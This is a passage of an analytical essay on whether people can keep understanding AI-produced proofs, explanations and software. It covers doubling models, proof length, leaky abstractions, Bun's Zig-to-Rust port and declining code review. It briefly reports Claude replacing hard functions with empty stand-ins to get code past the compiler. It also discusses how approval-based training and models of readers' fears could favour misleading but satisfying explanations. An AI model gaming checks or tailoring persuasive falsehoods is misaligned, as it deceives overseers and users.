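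Suppose AI ability doubles every D months and the understanding people gain from AI help rises with AI ability to the power a. If a is 1, a model that is twice as able gives people twice the understanding. If a is 0.5, it has to be four times as able to do that. Understanding then doubles every D/a months. With D at 4 months, AI ability grows 64-fold in two years, and the results for people who start level are as follows:

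| a | Understanding doubles every | Growth in understanding after two years | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | none | 64-fold |
| 0.25 | 16 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 | 4 months | 64-fold | none |

People keep pace only if a is at least 1. Any positive value raises their growth rate, so the hopeful view could be right in one sense even if people end up far behind. Tutoring trials can test whether stronger models teach better at all.

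The table assumes that results become harder to understand at the same rate as AI ability grows. If more capable systems also found simpler proofs, difficulty would grow more slowly than ability, and a smaller value of a would be enough.

Amdahl's law makes a high value of a hard to sustain. Suppose AI help becomes 64 times as effective over two years, but only for the four-fifths of learning that it can speed up. The mathematician then learns 4.7 times as fast as at the start, and because her limit is 5 times, later improvements add almost nothing. Her growth-rate gain has become a constant-factor gain. People who expect AI help to keep pace with AI ability therefore have to explain how the part of learning that it can't speed up keeps shrinking too.

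### Where the argument could fail

People may not need to follow everything. A patient does not need to understand every step in a drug's design, and a mathematician may care about only one lemma in a thousand-page proof. If people can understand large systems in layers, as another of the four views holds, the difficulty they face could grow much more slowly than the difficulty of the reasoning as a whole, and the D in the delay formula would be longer. This seems the best reply to the argument, provided people can tell which parts they need to look at.

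k could also be enormous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, a factor of about 229. Suppose a line took as long to read as ten words of ordinary English, which is surely optimistic. At an average reading speed, the long version would take six years of eight-hour working days and the short one 53 hours. If understanding improved by the same factor, people would fall behind the machines 31 months later than they otherwise would.

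But nobody has shown that it did. A shorter formal proof can be harder to follow, since each line may cover more of the argument, and someone can read all 76,000 lines without seeing why the theorem holds. The saving is also hard to repeat. A second cut of the same size would leave about 330 lines, and every theorem has a shortest possible proof in Lean. Even so, the example is a good reason not to assume k is close to 2.

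A better version of this objection is that k may grow with the size of the problem. For an argument with n steps, the search that Larkin and Simon counted takes about n² looks with a list but only a fixed multiple of n with a good diagram. If n doubles every four months, the work doubles every two months with the list and every four months with the diagram. The diagram's advantage therefore outgrows any fixed k. Even with the diagram, though, the reader's work keeps doubling, so she continues to fall behind, but more slowly.

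Finally, AI progress may be slower than the tests suggest, or slow down. Naam argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. By his calculation, AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and estimates based on the benchmark are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. He recognizes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, because even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If D is 4, a gap that size would mean a delay of 27 months. He therefore puts more weight on growth, and finds that the task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters expected.

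OpenAI's own figures are less favorable to Naam than this suggests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. This implies that the length of tasks agents could complete at this modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at 80 percent success, where growth may be slower, and his figure matters more to someone who relies on AI work without checking it. Both sets of numbers also depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and that may have changed as the agents improved.

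Future progress is even less certain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop of AI improving AI into stages. Better models supply more research labor, this labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. He thinks the apparent doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still appear later. METR, with low confidence, saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months.

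Slower progress would lengthen the argument's timetable but wouldn't refute the argument. If D rose to a year, a tenfold tool would give people more than three extra years instead of 13 months. A fixed boost would be enough permanently only if machine reasoning stopped getting more difficult, or got more difficult no faster than people learned.

### What evidence could fix

The size of the boost and the doubling time determine when people fall behind. Whether they fall behind at all depends on how h compares with g, and so on whether AI help improves fast enough. Researchers could estimate each quantity, though most of the studies would take longer than a typical trial:

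| Quantity | How researchers could estimate it |
|---|---|
| D, the time in which difficulty doubles (and so g) | Give experts results from successive AI models and record how long they need to pass an unaided test on each |
| k, the size of a single boost | Teach the same results with and without the tool and compare the hardest results each group can master |
| s, the share of learning that resists help | Keep improving the help and see where study time stops falling |
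| h, the growth rate of understanding | Follow people who use the tools for several years and test them, unaided, on harder and harder results |
| a, the return to better AI | Keep the lessons and the learners' level the same, change only the model that teaches, and compare unaided scores |

The study of D would need fair tests, and only people who already understand the results could write them. The study could therefore track difficulty only up to the point where the best experts fail. Past that point, researchers would know that people had fallen behind but not by how much.

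## The view that simple explanations of complex reasoning cannot be trusted

The hopeful view and the argument that people will fall behind both assume that what an AI system tells people is right, and differ on how much of it people can absorb. But a mathematician could easily follow a simple explanation of a theorem, teach it to her students and still be wrong about why the theorem holds, because the real reason is more complex than the explanation.

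On this view, some results may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Shortening the explanation enough to follow then means leaving something out, and the listener may be unable to tell whether the missing part matters. If people also choose among such shortened explanations, they will keep the ones they like.

The worry applies both to what AI systems produce and to how they produce it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* distinguishes the two, and reports that AI systems have already designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. An engineer may want to know why such a chip works or why the system chose that design, and a good explanation of one may not explain the other.

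### Truths without short explanations

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million 7s in a row have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look random. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

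A counting argument shows that few strings of bits can be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program that short. If the reasons for some truth resembled a record of coin tosses, nobody could summarize them without losing something.

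Real proofs, however, are not much like coin tosses, even when they are far too long to read. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that no such coloring exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

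The numbers up to 7,825 have 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings, a 2,356-digit number, so no computer could try them one at a time. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and used programs that rule out huge groups of colorings at once. The work took about two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. At six characters per word and an average reading speed, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 800,000 years to finish it.

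Mathematicians can still be confident that the theorem is true. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team reconstructed the proof and ran it through a checker that had been formally proved correct. The result depends only on whether the 19 lines of code Heule and colleagues wrote correctly translate the problem into yes/no conditions. Yet they write that, from a human point of view, such a proof is "a giant heap of random information."

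The 200-terabyte proof is not random in Kolmogorov's sense, because anyone with enough computing time can regenerate it from a few programs that take up a minute fraction of that space. The proof therefore contains little information, but unfolding it takes an enormous amount of computation, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

The difficulty is better described as computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than running it step by step. Wolfram's best-known candidate is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row of black and white cells takes its next color from its own current color and those of its two neighbors. The rule is short, but the sequence of colors the center cell takes looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to colors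 far along in that sequence. If a result depends on a process with no shortcut, a person can fully understand the rule and still have to trust the machine that ran it.

### Why a long proof does not rule out a short one

The triples theorem may have an explanation a person could follow, because finding a long proof doesn't rule out a shorter one.

If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another has to rule out a vast number before it can report this, and its record would look like random information. A short proof uses the colors of the squares. Opposite corners have the same color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. Nobody would find this proof by trimming the program's record, because the search doesn't use the colors.

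The computer proof of the four-color theorem got shorter. Appel and Haken's version relied on well over a thousand special arrangements of countries. In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a proof that needed 633, but it still leaves most of the checking to a computer.

Showing that no short proof exists is usually hopeless. An alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, too many to check, and a new axiom or definition might make an even shorter proof possible. Heule and colleagues leave open whether their theorem has a human-readable proof or whether their enormous list of cases is the best proof possible.

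Logic does guarantee that some theorems have no short proof. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) explains that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. If a formula could use a theorem's length to set a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could decide any statement by trying every proof up to that limit. So there is no such formula, and some theorems must have shortest proofs a million or even a billion times as long as the theorems themselves.

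Dean and Naibo used the impossibility result to argue that open questions would remain hard for computers. Recent AI-written proofs have cast some doubt on that prediction, but the point about proof length doesn't depend on it. We can't determine from logic whether the theorems people care about are among those with no short proof, so the argument's first step is true in general but unproven in nearly every case of interest.

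### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019) applies the same kind of counting to AI decisions in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. His related claim, incomprehensibility, is that some decisions have no fully accurate explanation that any human could completely understand.

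Yampolskiy's example is an AI system that approves or rejects mortgages after weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but nearly useless to the applicant. The system could instead name the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have gone the other way without them. Yampolskiy reasons that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. This is a form of lossless compression, and a counting argument shows that some data can't be losslessly compressed. A system that made only decisions it could explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

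The counting is correct, but it covers all possible decisions, so it is weak evidence about the ones AI systems make. Models learn by finding regularities in data, and regularities make compression possible. Yampolskiy's conclusion that no nontrivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable goes too far, because the domino argument is both. His standard of complete accuracy is also severe. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again may need only one correctly chosen fact.

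His more modest claim, that some decisions have no accurate explanation a person could follow, seems likely to be true of very capable systems. He compares these systems to a parent whose five-year-old asks where babies come from. The parent will give either a greatly simplified answer or a false one, and the child can't tell which.

### What an explanation leaves out

The triples theorem has a short explanation of a sort. In every successful coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one color, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so whichever color 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that color.

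This explanation is correct, and many readers will feel that they now see why the theorem holds, but they have understood only the last step. It leaves out why those four numbers must have those colors, and the best explanation anyone has for that is the computer search.

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) expects such gaps to grow. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can contain, but models have no such limit. If a model has a million parameters (its adjustable numbers), a 500-word explanation has one word for every 2,000 of them. If it has a trillion, the same explanation has one word for every 2 billion. Pictures can convey more than text, but in any given format, an explanation has to omit more detail as the model grows, so it becomes less faithful to what the model did.

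Parameter counts probably exaggerate the problem. Sarkar himself mentions the hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that could do the same job. He also points out that engineers predict how water flows from equations that ignore its molecules. A liter of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules, yet leaving them out does no harm for most purposes, so we can't judge an explanation by how much it omits.

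The omission can also be small and disastrous. Imagine an AI system that decides which patients with chest pain a hospital should admit. A doctor asks how it decides, and it answers that it admits patients with an abnormal heart tracing and sends the others home. Here is what it did with the last 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | System's decision | Decision the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
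| Abnormal tracing | 200 | Admit | Admit |
| Normal tracing, no other warning signs | 750 | Send home | Send home |
| Normal tracing, rare combination of other signs | 50 | Admit | Send home |

The rule matches the system's decisions for 950 of the 1,000 patients, or 95 percent. Suppose 80 of the patients had a condition that could kill them within days. Thirty of these had abnormal tracings, and the other 50 are the patients in the last row. The system admitted all 80, but a doctor who used the rule without the system would send those 50 home.

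The error could also lie in the system. If it had wrongly sent home 50 patients with abnormal tracings and had otherwise followed the rule, the rule would again match 95 percent of its decisions. A doctor who approved the system because the rule sounded sensible would have unknowingly approved those mistakes.

She could compare the rule with real decisions, but a small sample may miss the exceptions. If she picks 20 patients at random, the rule will match all 20 about 36 percent of the time. She would need 59 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exception, and about 3,000 if exceptions were one in a thousand. It would be much better to check the patients for whom a mistake would be worst, but choosing them requires knowledge of chest pain that isn't in the explanation.

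### Explanations that people like

An explanation may omit part of the reasoning by chance, but the omission is more likely if people prefer explanations that leave that part out.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, review experiments showing that people prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, and that reduce a phenomenon to more basic parts. Such explanations also tend to produce a feeling of understanding. Messeri and Crockett note that AI tools promise scientists answers with much the same qualities.

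When this feeling exceeds people's understanding, Messeri and Crockett call it an illusion of understanding. The illusion is easy to produce. In one experiment, people reported understanding a phenomenon better after merely learning that scientists understood it. In others, people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. People overestimate their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts or procedures. A scientist whose AI model predicts a phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy may feel that she understands the phenomenon, even though an accurate model may bear little relation to the process that generated the data.

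Messeri and Crockett also describe illusions that affect a whole field. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, or believe that a tool is neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and those in its training data. Scientists usually rely on colleagues to correct a mistaken explanation, but colleagues who all use the same tools may share the mistake. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in science, and their examples show that understanding can fail, but not how often.

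Training AI systems on reader approval could greatly amplify the effect of a mild preference for easy explanations, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone. Suppose 20 percent of a system's explanations of a result leave out something crucial. Readers approve 90 percent of these, because they are easy to follow, and only 50 percent of the complete ones. If each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to total 100 percent, the flawed share rises to 31 percent after one round and 83 percent after five. These numbers are invented, and the same process would remove the flawed explanations if readers could spot the omissions. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognize misleading explanations, which experiments can test.

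The selection may also become more precise as systems learn more about their readers. In 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is advancing fast enough to outpace people's grasp of how it works. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they argue people understand AI less and less while AI understands people better, and that AI systems can model people's fear, uncertainty and need to belong.

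The knowledge that would let an AI tutor mislead its student also helps a system find explanations that will satisfy her rather than teach her. Yampolskiy likewise expects advanced systems to be able to tailor believable falsehoods to a person's mental limits. Sarkar suggests a more ordinary possibility, in which a recommendation system learns to give whatever explanations keep people using it.

### Safe and unsafe simplifications

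One reply is that simplification alone does not make an explanation untrustworthy, since all teaching simplifies. Schools teach Newton's laws of motion, which are strictly false, yet engineers rely on them every day.

Newton's laws are safe to use because people know where they fail. The error in momentum is less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, but about 13 percent for an object moving at half the speed of light. A teacher can state this limit in one sentence, and students can apply it because they can find out how fast something is moving without knowing relativity.

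An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. Sarkar distinguishes a model that lacks some feature of the world from one that asserts the feature isn't there. Saying that the hospital's system looks at the heart tracing is incomplete, but saying that it looks only at the tracing is false, and a doctor who hears the first statement can easily remember the second. Telling a child that a seed and an egg join together leaves out nearly all of the biology, but she can build on it later, whereas she would have to unlearn the story that a stork brings babies. Successful predictions aren't enough to show that an explanation is incomplete rather than false, since astronomers predicted the planets' movements well for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the center.

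So a simplification can be safe if its limits are known, the listener can tell whether her case falls within them, and she can tolerate the mistakes that remain within them. The hospital's rule would meet these conditions if the system added that it doesn't apply to patients with certain blood results, and if those results covered all 50 exceptions. Without that warning, the rule doesn't meet them, however often it matches.

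This answers much of the worry, but a statement about where an explanation fails is itself an explanation, and it may also be too simple. Physicists know the limits of Newton's laws because they have a better theory and have measured the difference. If only a machine has worked through a result, no person has a fuller account to check the summary against, and the only assurance that the summary is accurate would come from the machine that wrote it. If the exceptions follow no pattern, a complete list of them could also be as hard to understand as the original reasoning.

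Checking that a simple explanation holds within its stated limits can still be much easier than understanding everything the system does within them. A computer could test the hospital's rule against the system's decisions for every kind of patient within those limits, or prove that the two always agree there, without anyone having to follow the proof. This is practical for small models but much harder for the largest neural networks. It also works only if a person understands what the computer has proved. A doctor can use the statement "The system admits every patient with an abnormal tracing" but not a theorem about millions of parameters.

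A little more information can be enough to make a simple explanation safe, as in the triples problem. Someone who hears only that 5,180, 5,865, 625 and 7,800 leave no color for 7,825 will probably think she knows why the theorem is true. If she also hears that a computer search determined the colors of those four numbers, and that the theorem's discoverers knew of no shorter reason, she can tell which step she understands and which she is taking on trust.

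## The view that people can keep up by understanding systems in layers

Someone who knows which steps of an explanation she is taking on trust can examine one of them when it matters. People who hold the layered view think everyone understands large things this way. An engineer, for example, treats each part of a system as a box with a known function and opens it only when she has a question about it. If the systems AI builds divide up the same way, she may never need to follow most of what is in them.

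### Parts within parts

The classic statement of this idea is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which argues that complex systems are very often hierarchies. They consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on down. For example, a body has organs, tissues and cells, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences.

Hierarchies are easier to understand if they have a property Simon called near-decomposability, meaning that parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict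 how the temperatures will change. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the other rooms' average temperatures.

Grouping parts into modules greatly reduces the number of interactions to consider in a large system. A million parts could interact in about 500 billion pairs. If they are grouped into modules of seven, which are themselves grouped into larger modules of seven, and so on, there are only about 3.5 million pairs of parts or modules directly within the same group.

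Computers are probably the best example of such a system. MIT's course on computer systems assigned Simon's paper for years, and Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, asked the students why the course included a paper on biology and sociology. Four transistors can make a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Nine of these gates can add one column of binary digits, and 64 copies of that circuit can add two 64-digit binary numbers. Real chips use faster designs, but even this simple one has 2,304 transistors, and a programmer uses all of them by typing a plus sign. The layers above the circuits are the processor's instructions, the operating system, programming languages and finally applications. Someone writing a spreadsheet program has to know that the plus sign adds, but not how the circuits do the addition.

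### Why size matters so little

Suppose every module has seven parts, matching Miller's old estimate of working memory capacity. Seven levels of modules then hold 7⁷ parts, or 823,543. A system with n parts needs log₇(n) levels, so a thousandfold increase in size adds fewer than 4. A million parts need about 7 levels, and a billion need about 11.

Suppose an engineer has a question that concerns only one branch of the system. At each level, she looks at seven parts, picks the one that matters and opens it. She inspects about 50 parts in the million-part system and about 75 in the billion-part one.

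The layered view is the strongest answer to the argument that a fixed boost only delays the day people fall behind. That argument depends on people's work doubling whenever the machine's does, but with layers each doubling adds only two and a half parts to inspect. If the system doubles in size every four months, it grows a thousandfold in 40 months, while the engineer has 50 percent more to inspect. A tool that made her 50 percent faster would let her keep up for those 40 months. By the delay formula, the same tool would gain her little more than two months. Someone who holds the layered view can therefore accept that human limits are fixed, that machines improve exponentially and that AI help brings only a constant-factor gain, and need only deny that people have to follow everything.

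The answer also doesn't depend on working memory holding seven items. If each module has four parts, in line with Cowan's estimate, the first system has about 10 levels and the second about 15, so the engineer inspects about 40 parts in the first and 60 in the second.

This depends on her having few questions. If parts are grouped in sevens at every layer, a million-part system has about 167,000 modules and a billion-part system has about 167 million. If the number of modules worth inspecting grows in proportion to the system, she falls behind as before.

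### Whether AI will build in layers

Simon argued that hierarchies are common because other complex systems take too long to build. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches with 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer telephones, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the small piece he is working on. If the chance of a call is 1 in 100 for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

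The argument depends on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call were 1 in 100,000, Tempus would finish 99 of every 100 watches he started, and Hora's extra assembly steps would take more time than they saved. An AI system that rarely loses its place may likewise have less reason than a person to build in modules, though it may still have other reasons, such as letting many copies of itself work on one program at once.

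Trained neural networks are harder to understand in layers. (The "layers" of a neural network are stages in its calculation and need not match levels in Simon's sense.) Training adjusts a network's parameters together, in whatever way reduces its errors, and nothing forces related functions into the same place, so a modular training program can produce a model that isn't modular. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite an observation by Judge, Nitzberg and Russell that designers don't write a network's behavior into its code, and that nobody can yet work it out from the code and the parameters.

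Researchers may yet find useful modules inside these networks. But Simon himself stressed that nearly decomposable systems, though common in nature, are a tiny share of all imaginable systems. He also left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it only looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't.

### Leaks

An abstraction is a simple description that lets people ignore what is inside a module. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software, explains how abstractions fail. Its first example is TCP, the method computers use to send web pages and email reliably. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose or garble messages, and it hides this by resending lost pieces. But if someone cuts the cable, nothing arrives, and if IP loses many pieces, everything slows down. A user who knows only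 that TCP is reliable can't explain either problem.

Spolsky concluded that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that this is too dogmatic, because software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the processor multiplies. The objection seems right about the answers, though the speed can still depend on the processor. According to the same passage, large programs would be impossible to maintain without abstractions.

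Even a moderate number of leaks would greatly increase the engineer's work. Suppose that at every level, one leak forces her to open two of the seven parts instead of one. With 7 levels, she opens 127 modules and inspects 889 parts. With 11 levels, she opens 2,047 modules and inspects 14,329 parts, about 16 times as many. Her work now doubles with each new level. A system that doubles in size every four months gains a level about every 11 months, so her work is growing exponentially again, though much more slowly than the system.

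Leaks also increase how much people have to learn. In *Leaky abstractions*, Willison (2002) quotes Spolsky's point that people can deal with leaks only by learning what the abstraction hides, so abstractions save time working but not time learning. Engineers who may have to look inside any component need to know the concepts used at every level, and the estimate of 50 parts assumes they already know them. Simon's account suggests that this learning is reduced to some extent, because hierarchies usually reuse a few kinds of part. For example, twenty amino acids make up an immense variety of proteins, and someone who understands one NAND gate understands them all.

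### Properties that cross modules

Some questions can't be answered by examining a single branch. For example, whether a program is secure depends on every route an attacker could take through it, including routes where each module works as its designer intended.

Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had many faults of this kind. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, lists one in a function that sends data over a network. The function stored the data's location in memory, then ran the user's code to calculate another value. If that code released the memory before the function sent the data, the function would read memory that had already been released. Someone who inspected the two pieces of code separately could miss the problem, because it came from the order in which they ran.

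Simon had to make a similar exception for economies. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he could not treat consumption as another module.

A computer can sometimes answer such a question for people. Bun's original language, Zig, left programmers to make sure that memory was released exactly once. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into a form the computer can run, rejects most code with this kind of fault. It skips some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe," which Sumner says make up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines. An engineer who is worried about memory can therefore start with those lines, although she may have to read the code around them too. This only works for properties that someone has stated precisely, and security involves much more than memory.

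### Summaries of summaries

An engineer who starts at the top relies on a summary of each module to decide which one to open. Suppose an AI system writes these summaries, and each has a 95 percent chance of correctly conveying the point she needs. If the errors are independent, the chance that the summaries convey what she needs at every layer is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent, for 7 layers and about 57 percent for 11.

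| Faithfulness of each summary | Preserved through 7 layers | Preserved through 11 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 57% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

To keep 95 percent overall, each summary has to be 99.3 percent faithful with 7 layers and 99.5 percent with 11. A larger system therefore raises the standard only slightly, and the hard part is reaching 99 percent at all. Smaller modules make this worse because they add layers. With four parts per module, summaries that are 95 percent faithful preserve about 60 percent through 10 layers and 46 percent through 15.

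Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If one misconception affects every summary, the overall figure could be as high as 95 percent, but the errors would be harder to find because the summaries would agree. If errors are independent, the engineer can look for contradictions between a summary and the seven below it, which is a small job at any level. But she will not check a module if its summary wrongly makes it seem irrelevant to her question.

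A set of summaries could also leave something out even if each one is perfectly faithful. Simon points out that an outline can show how the main parts relate to each other and how the pieces within each part relate, but not how a detail in one part connects to a detail in another. Leaks and security faults often come from such connections.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows which row of the table is most accurate. Bodkin and colleagues report that no leading AI company publishes figures on how well its documentation matches its software.

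### Half a million lines in 11 days

Software is where people have gone furthest in supervising AI work that they don't read in full. In May 2026 Sumner, who created the program Bun, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he estimates the job would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once under Sumner's supervision, did it in 11 days. Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use.

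Sumner worked mostly one level above the code. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, tried the process on three files, and then ran it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another made corrections. When Sumner saw a recurring problem, such as Claude replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins to get code past the compiler, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Before he accepted the translation, it passed Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million individual checks, on every type of computer that Bun supports. He also read "a lot" of the new code next to the original.

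This is good evidence that one person can direct a change to a program far too long to read in 11 days. It is much weaker evidence that people can understand a large system designed by AI. Sumner and his team already knew how Bun's parts fit together, and he had told Claude to preserve that structure. They also had the old program and its tests to compare against, which the makers of a new system wouldn't have.

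Sumner claims that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code. No one tested the team on this, and his own list of mistakes suggests an exception. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line ran an operation inside a check on its result. Zig always runs the operation, so a developer who relied on her knowledge of Zig would have misread the Rust line. The Rust version dropped the whole check, including the operation, from the copy that users receive, which sometimes broke a feature for updating web pages during development.

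### How much code people still read

Most companies don't have someone like Sumner overseeing a single project with a ready-made set of tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is added.

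The company roughly met the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. Reviewing did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

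These figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number with no comments from people roughly quadrupled. People were reading more, but the number of unread pull requests grew much faster, as we would expect if the fixed-factor argument is right.

Someone who holds the layered view could reply that the reviewers had sensibly stopped reading routine changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which gives this some support. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, and they did not measure whether anyone understood the code. How much a person must understand before software ships is, they say, an open question. Their data also don't show whether reviewers chose what to skip or ran out of time.

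Open-source projects show a similar trend. *On Autopilot?* (2026), an analysis of such projects, reports that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI had no explicit review before people closed them. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organizations and counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By mid-2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add.

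Some people at AI companies describe the change as a loss. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of models' work.

### Whether developers understand AI-written code

Few studies test understanding directly. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly more efficient. This is the most relevant evidence here, but it doesn't show how experienced engineers would do with a system whose overall design they know. An AI tool built to teach might also have a different effect from one that helps get the work done.

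He and colleagues cite two further studies whose findings seem to conflict. Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistants weakened developers' understanding and ownership of code. In a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues (2026) had developers extend code that others had written with AI, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain. Both could be right, since people may learn little about the code they produce with AI and still leave it in a form others can work with. The second result may matter more for the layered view because it concerns what happens when someone looks inside a component for the first time, although changing a program successfully is only part of understanding it.

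Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. Each important aspect would need at least one person who could explain it, so a team could divide the understanding among its members. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If only 1 in 20 would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

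The audits would require thorough knowledge of a project's design and code, but nobody would have to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what the industry already knows. No company has tried them yet. Auditors could also test the layered view by planting an error in one module's summary and seeing whether the team, working without AI, could trace a fault to that module.

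## Does expertise raise the limits of working memory?

An engineer who works through a system in layers can still hold only about four chunks, such as modules, in working memory. But she can think about more at once if a notation, diagram or word packs more into each chunk.

Few people could repeat 149162536496481 after hearing it once, because it has 15 digits. Someone who notices that it lists the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9 has to remember only that and can work out the rest. The word "continuous" helps a mathematician in the same way. Its formal definition has several parts, which a beginner has to keep in mind separately. The mathematician treats them as one item and has working memory left to consider what follows from it. Each shortcut helps only people who have already learned the squares or the definition it relies on.

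### Chess positions

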